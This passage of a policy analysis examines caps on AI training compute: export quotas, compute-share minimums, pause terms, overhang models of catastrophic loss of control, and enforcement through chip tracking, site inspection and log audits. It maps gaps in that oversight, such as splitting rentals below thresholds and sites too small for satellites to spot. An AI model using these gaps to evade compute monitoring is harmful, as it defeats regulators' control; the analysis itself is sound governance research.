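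**Split runs and rented compute** both require a rule for whose total the compute counts towards. The Commerce Department set one for companies from China and other restricted countries, effective 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that officials look at where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so using a foreign subsidiary does not avoid the requirement. Officials also add up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system.

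*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, describes two further provisions that a domestic cap could use. The licence requirement extends to customers who train models on a restricted company's behalf. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, officials presume that the supplier knows about a prohibited use.

The test for linked sites would work less well for a domestic cap, because a developer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of twenty unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at every one. Those 14,000 chips would be awkward to use for one large training run but suitable for hundreds of experiments. A domestic cap should therefore count all the chips each customer rents, wherever they are.

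### The 70 and 25 percent minimums

The AI Futures Project has the most developed proposal for a quota inside a company, which would set minimum shares of compute for particular uses. A company that divides 1,000 units of compute evenly between customers and research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, uses 500 for research. Under the proposal, at least 700 units would go to outside customers and at least 250 to published safety research, leaving at most 50 for making models more capable.

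The project assumes that published safety work would also advance capabilities, by about as much as another 50 units would. If staffing stayed the same, software progress would fall to about 48 percent of its old pace with this spillover and to 35 percent without it, according to Tadepalli's formula.

Requiring publication is meant to spare auditors from judging which research is really about safety. A company that did capability research with its safety compute would pay the full cost and then have to share the results with every competitor. But if companies have to publish everything, they may keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

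Because these details need testing, the project would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raise it later. If the customer minimum were 70 percent at that stage, the company would have 250 units left for capability work, five times as many as under the final rule. A government in a hurry could start the customer minimum at 90 percent, which would leave 50 units.

A company's quotas also depend on whether the law measures shares of the compute it uses or the compute it owns. Suppose a company owns 1,000 units but its customers want only 600. If the law measures shares of compute in use, the company can run 857 units (600 for customers, 214 for safety and 43 for capabilities) and must leave 143 idle. If the law measures shares of compute owned, the company has to find buyers for another 100 units, probably by cutting prices or giving the service away. Measuring compute in use seems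 better, because measuring compute owned would push companies to create artificial demand.

A percentage cap also allows very different amounts of training at different companies, which is another reason to add an absolute ceiling. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5 percent of them to do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP a quarter. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would power very roughly 1.9 million H100s, and 5 percent of those could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter. OpenAI could therefore match the estimated compute of Grok 4 in about five months while complying with the cap.

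### Dividing a total among companies

An absolute ceiling for the whole industry has to be divided among companies. Suppose companies A, B and C used 600, 300 and 100 units for research last quarter, company D is about to enter the market, and the government caps the total at 500.

| Method | Units for A, B, C and D | Whom it favours | How companies could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 125, 125, 125, 125 | Small companies and entrants | Registering several companies |
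| Past use | 300, 150, 50, 0 | Incumbents | Using more compute before the baseline date |
| Auction | Depends on bids | Companies with the most money | Buying units to keep them from rivals |
| Tradable permits | Any of the above, then whatever companies trade | Companies whose first share exceeds their needs | Exaggerating needs to get permits to sell |

Equal shares would cut A's research compute by 79 percent but give C more than it used before. D might not be ready to use its share, which would make the real limit lower than 500.

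Quotas based on past use are quick to set because the records already exist. Officials would have to choose a baseline date from before companies expected a cap, as Brazil did with its electricity quotas. But AI companies' compute grows much faster than households' electricity use. If company A had quadrupled its compute over the past year, a quota of half its year-old baseline would leave it with an eighth of its current compute, while a company that hadn't grown would keep half. A more recent baseline would be fairer, but companies would have had more warning and time to inflate it.

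An auction removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, because a company that overstates its needs has to pay for the extra units. It also lets a well-funded new company buy a quota. But A could buy most of the 500 units, partly to use them and partly to keep them from B. A limit on how much any one company can hold would reduce this risk.

Trading could cause a similar problem however the quotas were first divided. Emissions trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Compute is different, because 500 units in one training run can produce a more capable model than 125 units at each of four companies. Tradable permits would therefore also need a limit on the size of each training run.

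Governments could also ask companies what they need, but this tends to work badly, as the wartime claims for steel showed. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China was considering letting its companies import 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, less than half of what they had requested. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the request was padding by companies that expected a cut.

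For a six-month cap, dividing quotas by past use is probably the least bad method. An entrant would lose only six months, and an exemption for small users could protect companies that are just starting. Over several years, the same method would keep the current leaders ahead, so an auction with limits on how much quota each company can hold would be better.

### Country quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

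The U.S. government has already written quotas for AI chips. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule would have set no limit for eighteen close allies. It would have allowed most other countries, though not adversaries such as China, to import up to about 50,000 advanced GPUs each, or 100,000 if their governments signed an agreement with Washington.

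The AI Diffusion Framework measured quotas in total processing performance (TPP). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the basic country quota as 790 million TPP. Dividing quotas equally had the fault of ignoring population. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta, with about half a million.

Within each country, the quota worked on a first-come, first-served basis. Officials would presume approval for each licence until the country had used up its allocation, and generally refuse after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to show each country's running total on a public dashboard. This would have helped with planning, but it would also have let buyers see when an allocation was running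 low and rush to use what was left.

Small orders were exempt. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, sets the limit at 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, for each end user in each calendar year. Buyers could not use distributors and had to notify the bureau when they reached the limit. Because the allowance restarted each year, a buyer could take 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January. Thirty buyers taking the full allowance would have added 51,000 chips in one year, more than the basic quota for the whole country.

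A company that met strict security standards could also apply for "validated" status, which would let it buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years, more than six times its country's basic quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips would not count against the country's allocation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this arrangement as an incentive for foreign companies to adopt American standards.

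The country quotas applied mainly to medium-sized buyers without validated status. That was reasonable for a policy meant to control who got the chips, but it would be a serious flaw in a cap on the total. A training cap with similar exemptions should subtract the exempt amounts from the total before dividing the rest into quotas.

The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American allies and partners. The rule of November 2026 formally repealed the quotas, along with the small-order exemption and the validated-company programme. The episode is good evidence about the politics of quotas, but not about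 whether companies would have complied with them.

Officials considered dividing buyers by the size of their orders. Fudan University describes a March 2026 draft whose lowest tier covered orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, with stricter licensing for larger orders. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft before publication.

### Volume limits on the H200

In January 2026 the government began allowing case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau at 50 percent of the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

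The bureau counts American shipments from the day the product went on sale until the licence application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers by then, it could send 500,000 to China within a few months, even if the American sales had taken two years. The ratio also applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip would have its own quota. A government that wanted to cap compute would do better to set one total for all chips.

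Exporters must also show that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. They supply the sales figures themselves, although the bureau says it will check them routinely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. A domestic limit on chip deliveries could copy these checks, which are fairly cheap.

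Washington then divided the sales among buyers. It approved ten Chinese companies, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland, according to James' *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). If all ten bought the maximum, the total would be a million chips.

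Far fewer chips arrived. In July, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Several large Chinese companies later received about 10,000 each. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why.

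Financial Express also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported from these products in China for the quarter, which would be only $4,000 a chip. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025. Either the count is much too high or most of the chips were not in that quarter's sales. China's import restrictions seem to have limited the trade before the American ratio did, so nobody has really tested the ratio.

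The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had earlier proposed limiting China's total compute instead. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, warned the Commerce Department of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", meaning that many weak chips can add up to a powerful cluster. He wanted to keep China's total, including chips it makes itself, to 10 percent of America's. This limit would leave no gap between products, but officials would need a reliable estimate of how many chips China produces.

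### Exemptions for medicine, safety and defence

Exempting small users from a cap can protect most medical research without anyone having to judge its purpose. A developer with 1,700 H100s could train the protein model AlphaFold 2 in under two days but would need nearly five years to reach 10^26 operations. The exemption would therefore cover hospitals, universities and most specialised drug-discovery companies.

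Exemptions by purpose are riskier because one model can have many uses. A frontier developer could truthfully say that doctors will use its next general-purpose model. The November 2026 rule on rented compute has such an exemption for the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Recommendation is a fairly distinct activity, but someone still has to check that the exempt chips are being used for it.

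If a large medical or safety project needs more compute than the small-user limit allows, officials could exempt it but restrict where the resulting model goes. Under the H200 rules, cloud companies that receive the chips may not share the parameters of models trained on them with any user not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. A developer with exempt compute could similarly promise to keep the model with the hospital or laboratory that needed it, and lose the exemption if it used the model in a commercial product.

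Defence is the hardest case, since the government would be granting exemptions to itself. A company could train a frontier model under a military contract and later sell a version to the public. The safest arrangement is probably a separate defence quota inside the national total, so that any increase for the military reduces what remains for everyone else. Auditors with security clearances could count the FLOP without learning what the model was for.

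### Lowering the limit as algorithms improve

One way to keep a limit equally strict as algorithms improve is to choose a fixed benchmark score and measure each quarter how much compute a developer needs to reach it:

new limit = old limit × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed last quarter)

If the requirement fell from 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit would fall by 25 percent. Four such cuts in a year would reduce it about threefold, which matches the slower estimates of algorithmic progress. Companies would have a reason to hide their best methods, so the auditors would need to see internal experiments as well as published models.

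The AI Futures Project would adjust the minimum shares according to how capable the companies' models are, including unreleased ones. It would keep some of the capability tests private so that companies couldn't train for them. Small changes in the shares would have large effects. With 1,000 units of compute, raising the customer minimum from 70 to 72 percent would cut capability compute from 50 units to 30.

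Companies also need to know the cap early enough to plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised a three-year roadmap for the AI Diffusion quotas but declined to give figures for later years, because the technology and international conditions were changing too quickly. A workable compromise might be to lower the cap automatically every quarter and let officials make the cut larger if measured progress is faster than expected.

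A falling limit could also interrupt training runs already under way. Letting each run keep the limit from its start date would prevent that, but companies would rush to start long runs before the next cut. A quarterly budget avoids this rush by counting compute in the quarter when developers use it. A developer planning a 90-day run would then need to know at most two quarterly budgets in advance.

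## How long should a cap last, and how should it end?

Quarterly budgets set what a company may train over the next few months, but its larger decisions depend on when the limits will end. A six-month cap gives developers little reason to change their plans, while a cap with no end date could outlast the reasons for it. The best compromise is probably a minimum of about a year, followed by regular reviews and an automatic expiry date. The cap should also end gradually, because by one calculation, a lab that resumed at full speed after a one-year pause could make up more than half of the lost time using chips it received during the pause.

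### The terms on offer

| Proposal | Minimum term | What ends the restriction | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Six months | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data-centre moratorium | None | Laws on the listed subjects, one of which expressly ends it | It continues |
| Pause in the superintelligence bill | None | A fully staffed department that has issued safety rules | It continues |
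| Amodei's wait for each new model | 60 to 90 days | Time, unless an agency extends it | It ends |

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause developing shared safety protocols. But they did not say whether the pause should continue if the protocols were not ready after six months.

The data-centre bill has a detailed release condition but no minimum term. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Energy Department would report to Congress every quarter on matters such as water, electricity, noise and wages, which would not help Congress decide whether AI had become safer.

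In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes a delay before each new frontier model is used to build its successor. He compares the delay to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). A qualified agency could extend the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay for itself, which exempts safety work, and may lengthen it.

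In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls a 14-day wait inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would go through six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12–18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. A developer could also face fewer waits by making fewer, larger jumps between models.

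### What a minimum term does

If officials can lift a cap at any time, companies have a reason to lobby against it continually. They will also keep their training teams, data and chip orders ready for an early restart. A minimum term makes that lobbying less rewarding. It also makes it easier for safety groups to hire researchers for year-long projects and for cloud customers to sign contracts for the chips that training no longer uses.

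A promise about how long a cap will last is only as firm as the law that sets it. A president can revoke an executive order the next day, but shortening a term written into a statute takes another act of Congress. The AI Diffusion quotas, which were only agency rules, were withdrawn before they took effect.

Companies may wait out a short cap. A developer whose next large run is five months away loses only a month to a six-month cap, and can spend the other five months preparing data and designing the run. Existing contracts also encourage waiting, because a company that has to pay for its chips anyway has little reason to reorganise for six months. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Fortune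 later reported, from a securities filing in November, that all of the company's future spending commitments came to about $895 billion.

Short delays can be useful. Anthropic used its six-week delay in pre-training to move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore has both a minimum term and a release condition, though Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition.

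A six-week delay suits security repairs because engineers already know how to make them. Learning to control a more capable model may take much longer. A cap of at least a year would give researchers more time and make it worthwhile for companies to reassign staff and rent out chips. It would also allow for slow early enforcement, such as in Japan, which needed seven months to make its chip limits work.

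### Reviews, sunsets and release conditions

A long cap may become permanent by default. Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the danger of restarting will always feel more immediate than the benefits. Officials could therefore postpone the restart each time its date arrived. The one-year ban on data centres in St. Charles, Missouri, has become permanent.

A cap with a sunset clause ends by default unless its supporters win a vote to keep it. But companies could stall until the cap expires, and it could end by accident if Congress missed the deadline, as it did when the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025. A safer sunset would move companies to a looser limit for a few months before removing the limit.

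A release condition gives companies a reason to solve the problem that led to the cap, but only if they can affect whether the condition is met. They can improve their performance on a safety test, but they cannot make Congress agree on electricity bills and union jobs. The condition in the superintelligence bill would depend mostly on the president. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts in the new department empty, and one who disliked it could fill them quickly and approve weak rules.

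Amodei would bar companies from training or deploying more capable systems until they met the corresponding safety standards. A law could combine this rule with a sunset. For example, it could keep the cap in place for 12 months and then have independent testers review the evidence every three months. Officials could start to relax the cap once the companies' systems passed, and the law would expire after two years unless Congress renewed it.

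### How compute builds up during a pause

The best-known objection to a pause is that it creates a compute overhang. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute and uses 500 for research. The government stops the research but not chip deliveries, and the lab's compute keeps doubling every six months, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The lab has 2,000 units after six months and 4,000 after a year.

If the lab then returns to spending half its compute on research, it will have 2,000 units for research, four times as many as when it stopped. It would need only the original 500 units, or one eighth of its compute, to repeat its old path. It could stay on that path with the same one-eighth share because its total compute would keep growing. Every advance would then arrive exactly a year late, and the lab could use the other seven eighths for customers and safety research.

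Research speed grows more slowly than compute, and the economist Li Gan assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. The table applies Gan's equations to the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The pause comes at the start, and the lab then goes back to using half its compute for research.

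| Length of pause | Compute when the lab resumes | Share needed to repeat the old path | Length of the transition after the pause | Final delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1/2 | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 2× | 1/4 | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 1/8 | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 1/32 | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

Even with the overhang, a 12-month pause delays the most capable AI, but only by about five months. Developers also pass through the dangerous stages faster. In this example, the lab would cover the upper half of the capability range in about two months instead of three, so testers would have less time to find a problem in one model before the next one arrived.

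The real overhang could be larger, because companies would also develop better methods and stockpile training data. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models and governments can no longer control them.

On the other hand, companies might order fewer chips if they could not train on them. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate under every rule. Non-cancellable contracts make this assumption fairly realistic for a pause of a few months, but much less realistic for one lasting several years.

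### When a pause lowers risk in Gan's model

Gan models a lab that divides its growing compute among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. "Catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its chance at any moment depends on how capable the current model is, how fast the lab is advancing, and how much safety researchers have learned:

risk per month = (risk from running the current model + risk per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

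A pause removes the risk from new advances while it lasts, but the current model keeps running and still poses a risk. Safety knowledge reduces both risks, and Gan's main version assumes that this knowledge keeps its full value for later models.

The numbers in the model are assumptions. Gan took the main ones from the AI Futures Project's example, including its 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and its estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a lab that had stopped. Gan chose others for illustration, such as an even split between the risk from running models and the risk from advancing.

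The most important number is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred a value from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause. On this assumption, a month of safety research at the lab's usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates", and also cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent.

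A short pause lowers the total risk if its benefit exceeds its cost:

net benefit of a month = (safety knowledge gained × risk still ahead) − risk from running the current model for another month

Early in the transition, nearly all of the risk is still ahead and the current model is fairly safe, so pausing helps. Near the end, the current model is dangerous and there is less risk left to prevent. If safety research continues at its usual level and compute stays constant during the pause, an extra month of pausing starts to do more harm than good about 16 months into the 18-month transition.

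In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the lab moves its research compute to safety during the pause and then repeats its old path. If the pause starts six weeks later and the lab then returns to its full research share, the risk is 20 percent. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the safety work, and a smaller part comes from the slower restart.

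If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk by keeping dangerous models in use for longer. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and requiring researchers to use models at least 21 months old adds 16.8 points. The AI Futures Project proposes a nine-month lag, so the 16.8-point figure is weak evidence about its plan.

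A year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The extra chips let the lab pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so its most dangerous models run for less time before the transition ends. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

This result does not answer the overhang objection, because Gan assumes that making the same advances twice as fast adds no risk, whereas people who worry about an overhang think that speed itself is dangerous. Gan acknowledges that a fast catch-up could add risk if they are right.

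### What customers would lose

Gan also estimates how much customers would lose if a lab kept monthly risk below a fixed limit while delaying AI by no more than a year. In the strictest version, the lab spends a year on safety research alone. It then uses one eighth of its compute to repeat its old path and the rest for more safety work. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services. The remaining chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes.

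If regulators could be confident that safety research was as productive as in the main scenario, the lab would need only seven and a half months of pure safety work. It could then give 39 percent of its compute to customers. Customers would lose about 4 percent of the value over five years, but about half over two years. The five-year losses look small mainly because Gan assumes that AI services become far more valuable later. The model also leaves out that a company with no customers for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for its chips.

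Gan's comparison of rules also applies to the choice between a fixed term and a release condition. A fixed term makes the delay predictable but leaves the remaining risk uncertain, while a condition based on risk does the reverse. In Gan's scenario, the limit on monthly risk delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

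Reviews should check both whether current models pass their tests and how fast safety research is progressing. If a year of work has produced almost nothing, another year of the same work may not help much.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so each month of delay has a cost in lives. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the best time to wait before launching superintelligence is:

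best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful launch.

Suppose the initial risk is 20 percent. According to the formula, waiting is not worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year. The best wait is about eight months if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, and about two and a half years if it halves the risk every year. At 90 percent a year, the best wait falls to about 15 months, because most of the risk is soon gone.

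Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. He advises moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That pause would usually last from a few months to a few years. Developers should launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them.

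This argument counts against an early cap on training, because it would delay the system that Bostrom most wants researchers to study. He also warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when a pause would help more.

The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and notes that even very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if they reduce the risk of extinction. A reader on LessWrong objected that the calculation assumes away most moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it in favour of going faster. Bostrom replied that the calculation tests one part of a fuller moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent".

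In the main version of Gan's model, the best time for a year-long pause is right at the start. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time moves to about month nine. On those assumptions, pausing at once instead of waiting until month nine raises the chance of catastrophe only a little, from 27 to 30 percent.

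A late pause is also hard to time. In Gan's scenario, AI advances through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which is less time than Congress usually takes to pass a law. A government that preferred Bostrom's approach would need to pass a law well in advance and let a capability test trigger the pause.

### Ending a cap in stages

Governments could reduce the overhang by lifting a cap gradually. The AI Futures Project's proposals suggest an order. After a full pause, companies could resume training on the condition that they reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and safety, or that they use only older models for research. Limits based on assessed risk would come last, because they take the most preparation.

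A FLOP budget would allow a smoother end to a pause. For example, a company might have used 10^26 FLOP a quarter for research before a one-year pause. After the pause, half of its larger chip stock could do 4 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter. Officials could start its budget at the old 10^26 and let it double every six months, the same rate at which its chip capacity grows. The company's research compute would then grow as it would have without the pause, but a year later. Removing the budget after that would still allow a fourfold jump.

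If the budget doubled every three months instead, research would take a quarter of the company's compute after six months and half after a year. The limit would then no longer restrict the company, and officials could remove it without causing a jump. The drawback is that progress would be somewhat faster during that year.

Governments could also prevent much of the overhang by limiting chip deliveries during the pause. The data-centre moratorium would restrict new capacity but not training, so a government that wanted to pause training without letting capacity build up would need to limit both. It would also have to decide what happens to the chips that factories keep making. If manufacturers stored them and delivered them all when the pause ended, the overhang would build up in their warehouses instead.

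However, the growth in compute would also let a lab repeat its old path with one eighth of its chips and use much of the rest for safety. Without new deliveries, the same research would again take half of its chips. For a pause of up to a year, it seems better to let deliveries continue and restrict how companies use the chips afterwards. For a longer pause, limits on deliveries look necessary because the possible jump becomes so large. If its compute doubled every six months, a company would have 16 times as much after two years as when it stopped.

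Neither approach would remove the methods that researchers develop during a pause. If algorithms became twice as efficient in that time, the first quarter's budget would have to be 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match what 10^26 FLOP could do before the pause. Each later increase could depend on the most recent safety tests, so officials could hold the budget steady after a bad result without stopping all training again.

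## How would breaches be detected and punished?

Officials could probably detect most serious breaches of a domestic cap on a few large developers with methods that already exist, mainly chip sales records, site inspections and audits of compute logs. Devices that automatically distinguish training from inference have worked in laboratory tests but are not ready to support a prosecution. Penalties are less settled. Proposals range from revenue-linked fines to dissolving the company, and the harshest may deter less than they seem to, because officials would hesitate to use them.

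*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. Most of the eight plans it reviews focus on monitored facilities. That emphasis suits a short domestic cap, because the largest developers already have well-known sites and would have little time to build secret ones.

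| Method | What it shows | Does it work today? | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and delivery records | How many chips each company has bought | Yes, for most chips | Suppliers' customers; each company's capacity |
| Site visits, satellite images and electricity records | Where chips are, and roughly how hard they are working | Yes, for large sites | Site layout and power use |
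| Auditors with access to compute logs | What the chips have been doing | Yes, if companies must cooperate | Research plans and code |
| Whistleblowers | Secret runs and false records | Yes, but unpredictably | Whatever the employee discloses |
| Power, chip and network monitoring | Whether chips are training or serving customers | Mostly in tests | From very little to users' messages, depending on the device |

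### Counting the chips

A regulator would start with the suppliers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests making the main chipmakers hand over detailed production and sales records, which inspectors could compare with the compute that companies declare. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Better tracing would probably reduce the number of unexplained chips to about a million, still ten times as many as the company in the earlier example has.

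Sales records don't show where the chips are now, although checking them doesn't expose a developer's research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech solution where inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately if they had the right to enter. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many small sites work as one.

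### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites use ordinary commercial cooling equipment.

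Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the compute limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a site too small for satellites to find could not break that limit during a six-month cap. But 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Scher agreement, in about a month.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. The estimate for openly visible sites comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

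Electricity records can help identify sites to investigate. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to spot in a utility's records, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads, and the United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency-mining sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. A domestic regulator could resolve most of these cases by visiting the site.

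### Auditors inside the companies

Finding out how known chips have been used requires checking the company's records. Scher and Thiergart call the basic method "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of the work run on its chips, and outsiders verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a breach.

The company in the earlier example has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Auditors could therefore rule out a hidden run of that size by verifying 68 percent of the total. They would have to verify 97 percent to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 99.7 percent for 10^24.

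With a quarterly budget, the law could count as research every chip-hour that the company cannot explain, which would give the company a strong reason to keep good records. Auditors could then re-run a sample of the declared jobs to check whether they produce the same results.

Much of the information inspectors would need already exists. AI Frontiers notes that AI companies save logs of their experiments, and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes. It proposes giving inspectors read-only access to logs, code and internal messages, and the right to question staff. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute. The AI Futures Project suggests vetting auditors and negotiating their access before a cap begins. It adds that AI systems could read some of this material, since a company can erase an AI system's memory afterwards.

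An arrangement at Anthropic is already fairly close to this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the withheld details.

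Auditors enforcing a cap could count chip-hours without knowing a model's architecture, but they would need to know it to re-run a training job. They would also have to check a company's claim about how much compute it used for customers. They could first compare the claim with the company's bills and network traffic, and ask for a sample of customer records only if the figures disagreed.

Companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the safeguards under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. METR (2026) sorts the information it receives into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its own staff. Even so, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues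 that the laboratories have not fully delivered the "employee-like access" they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

AI Frontiers accepts that the inspectors it proposes would see trade secrets, but argues that foreign governments can already steal many of them. That argument won't reassure a company that worries mainly about local competitors.

A cap would also need auditors the companies did not choose. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that the current arrangements are voluntary. It also reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

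### Whistleblowers

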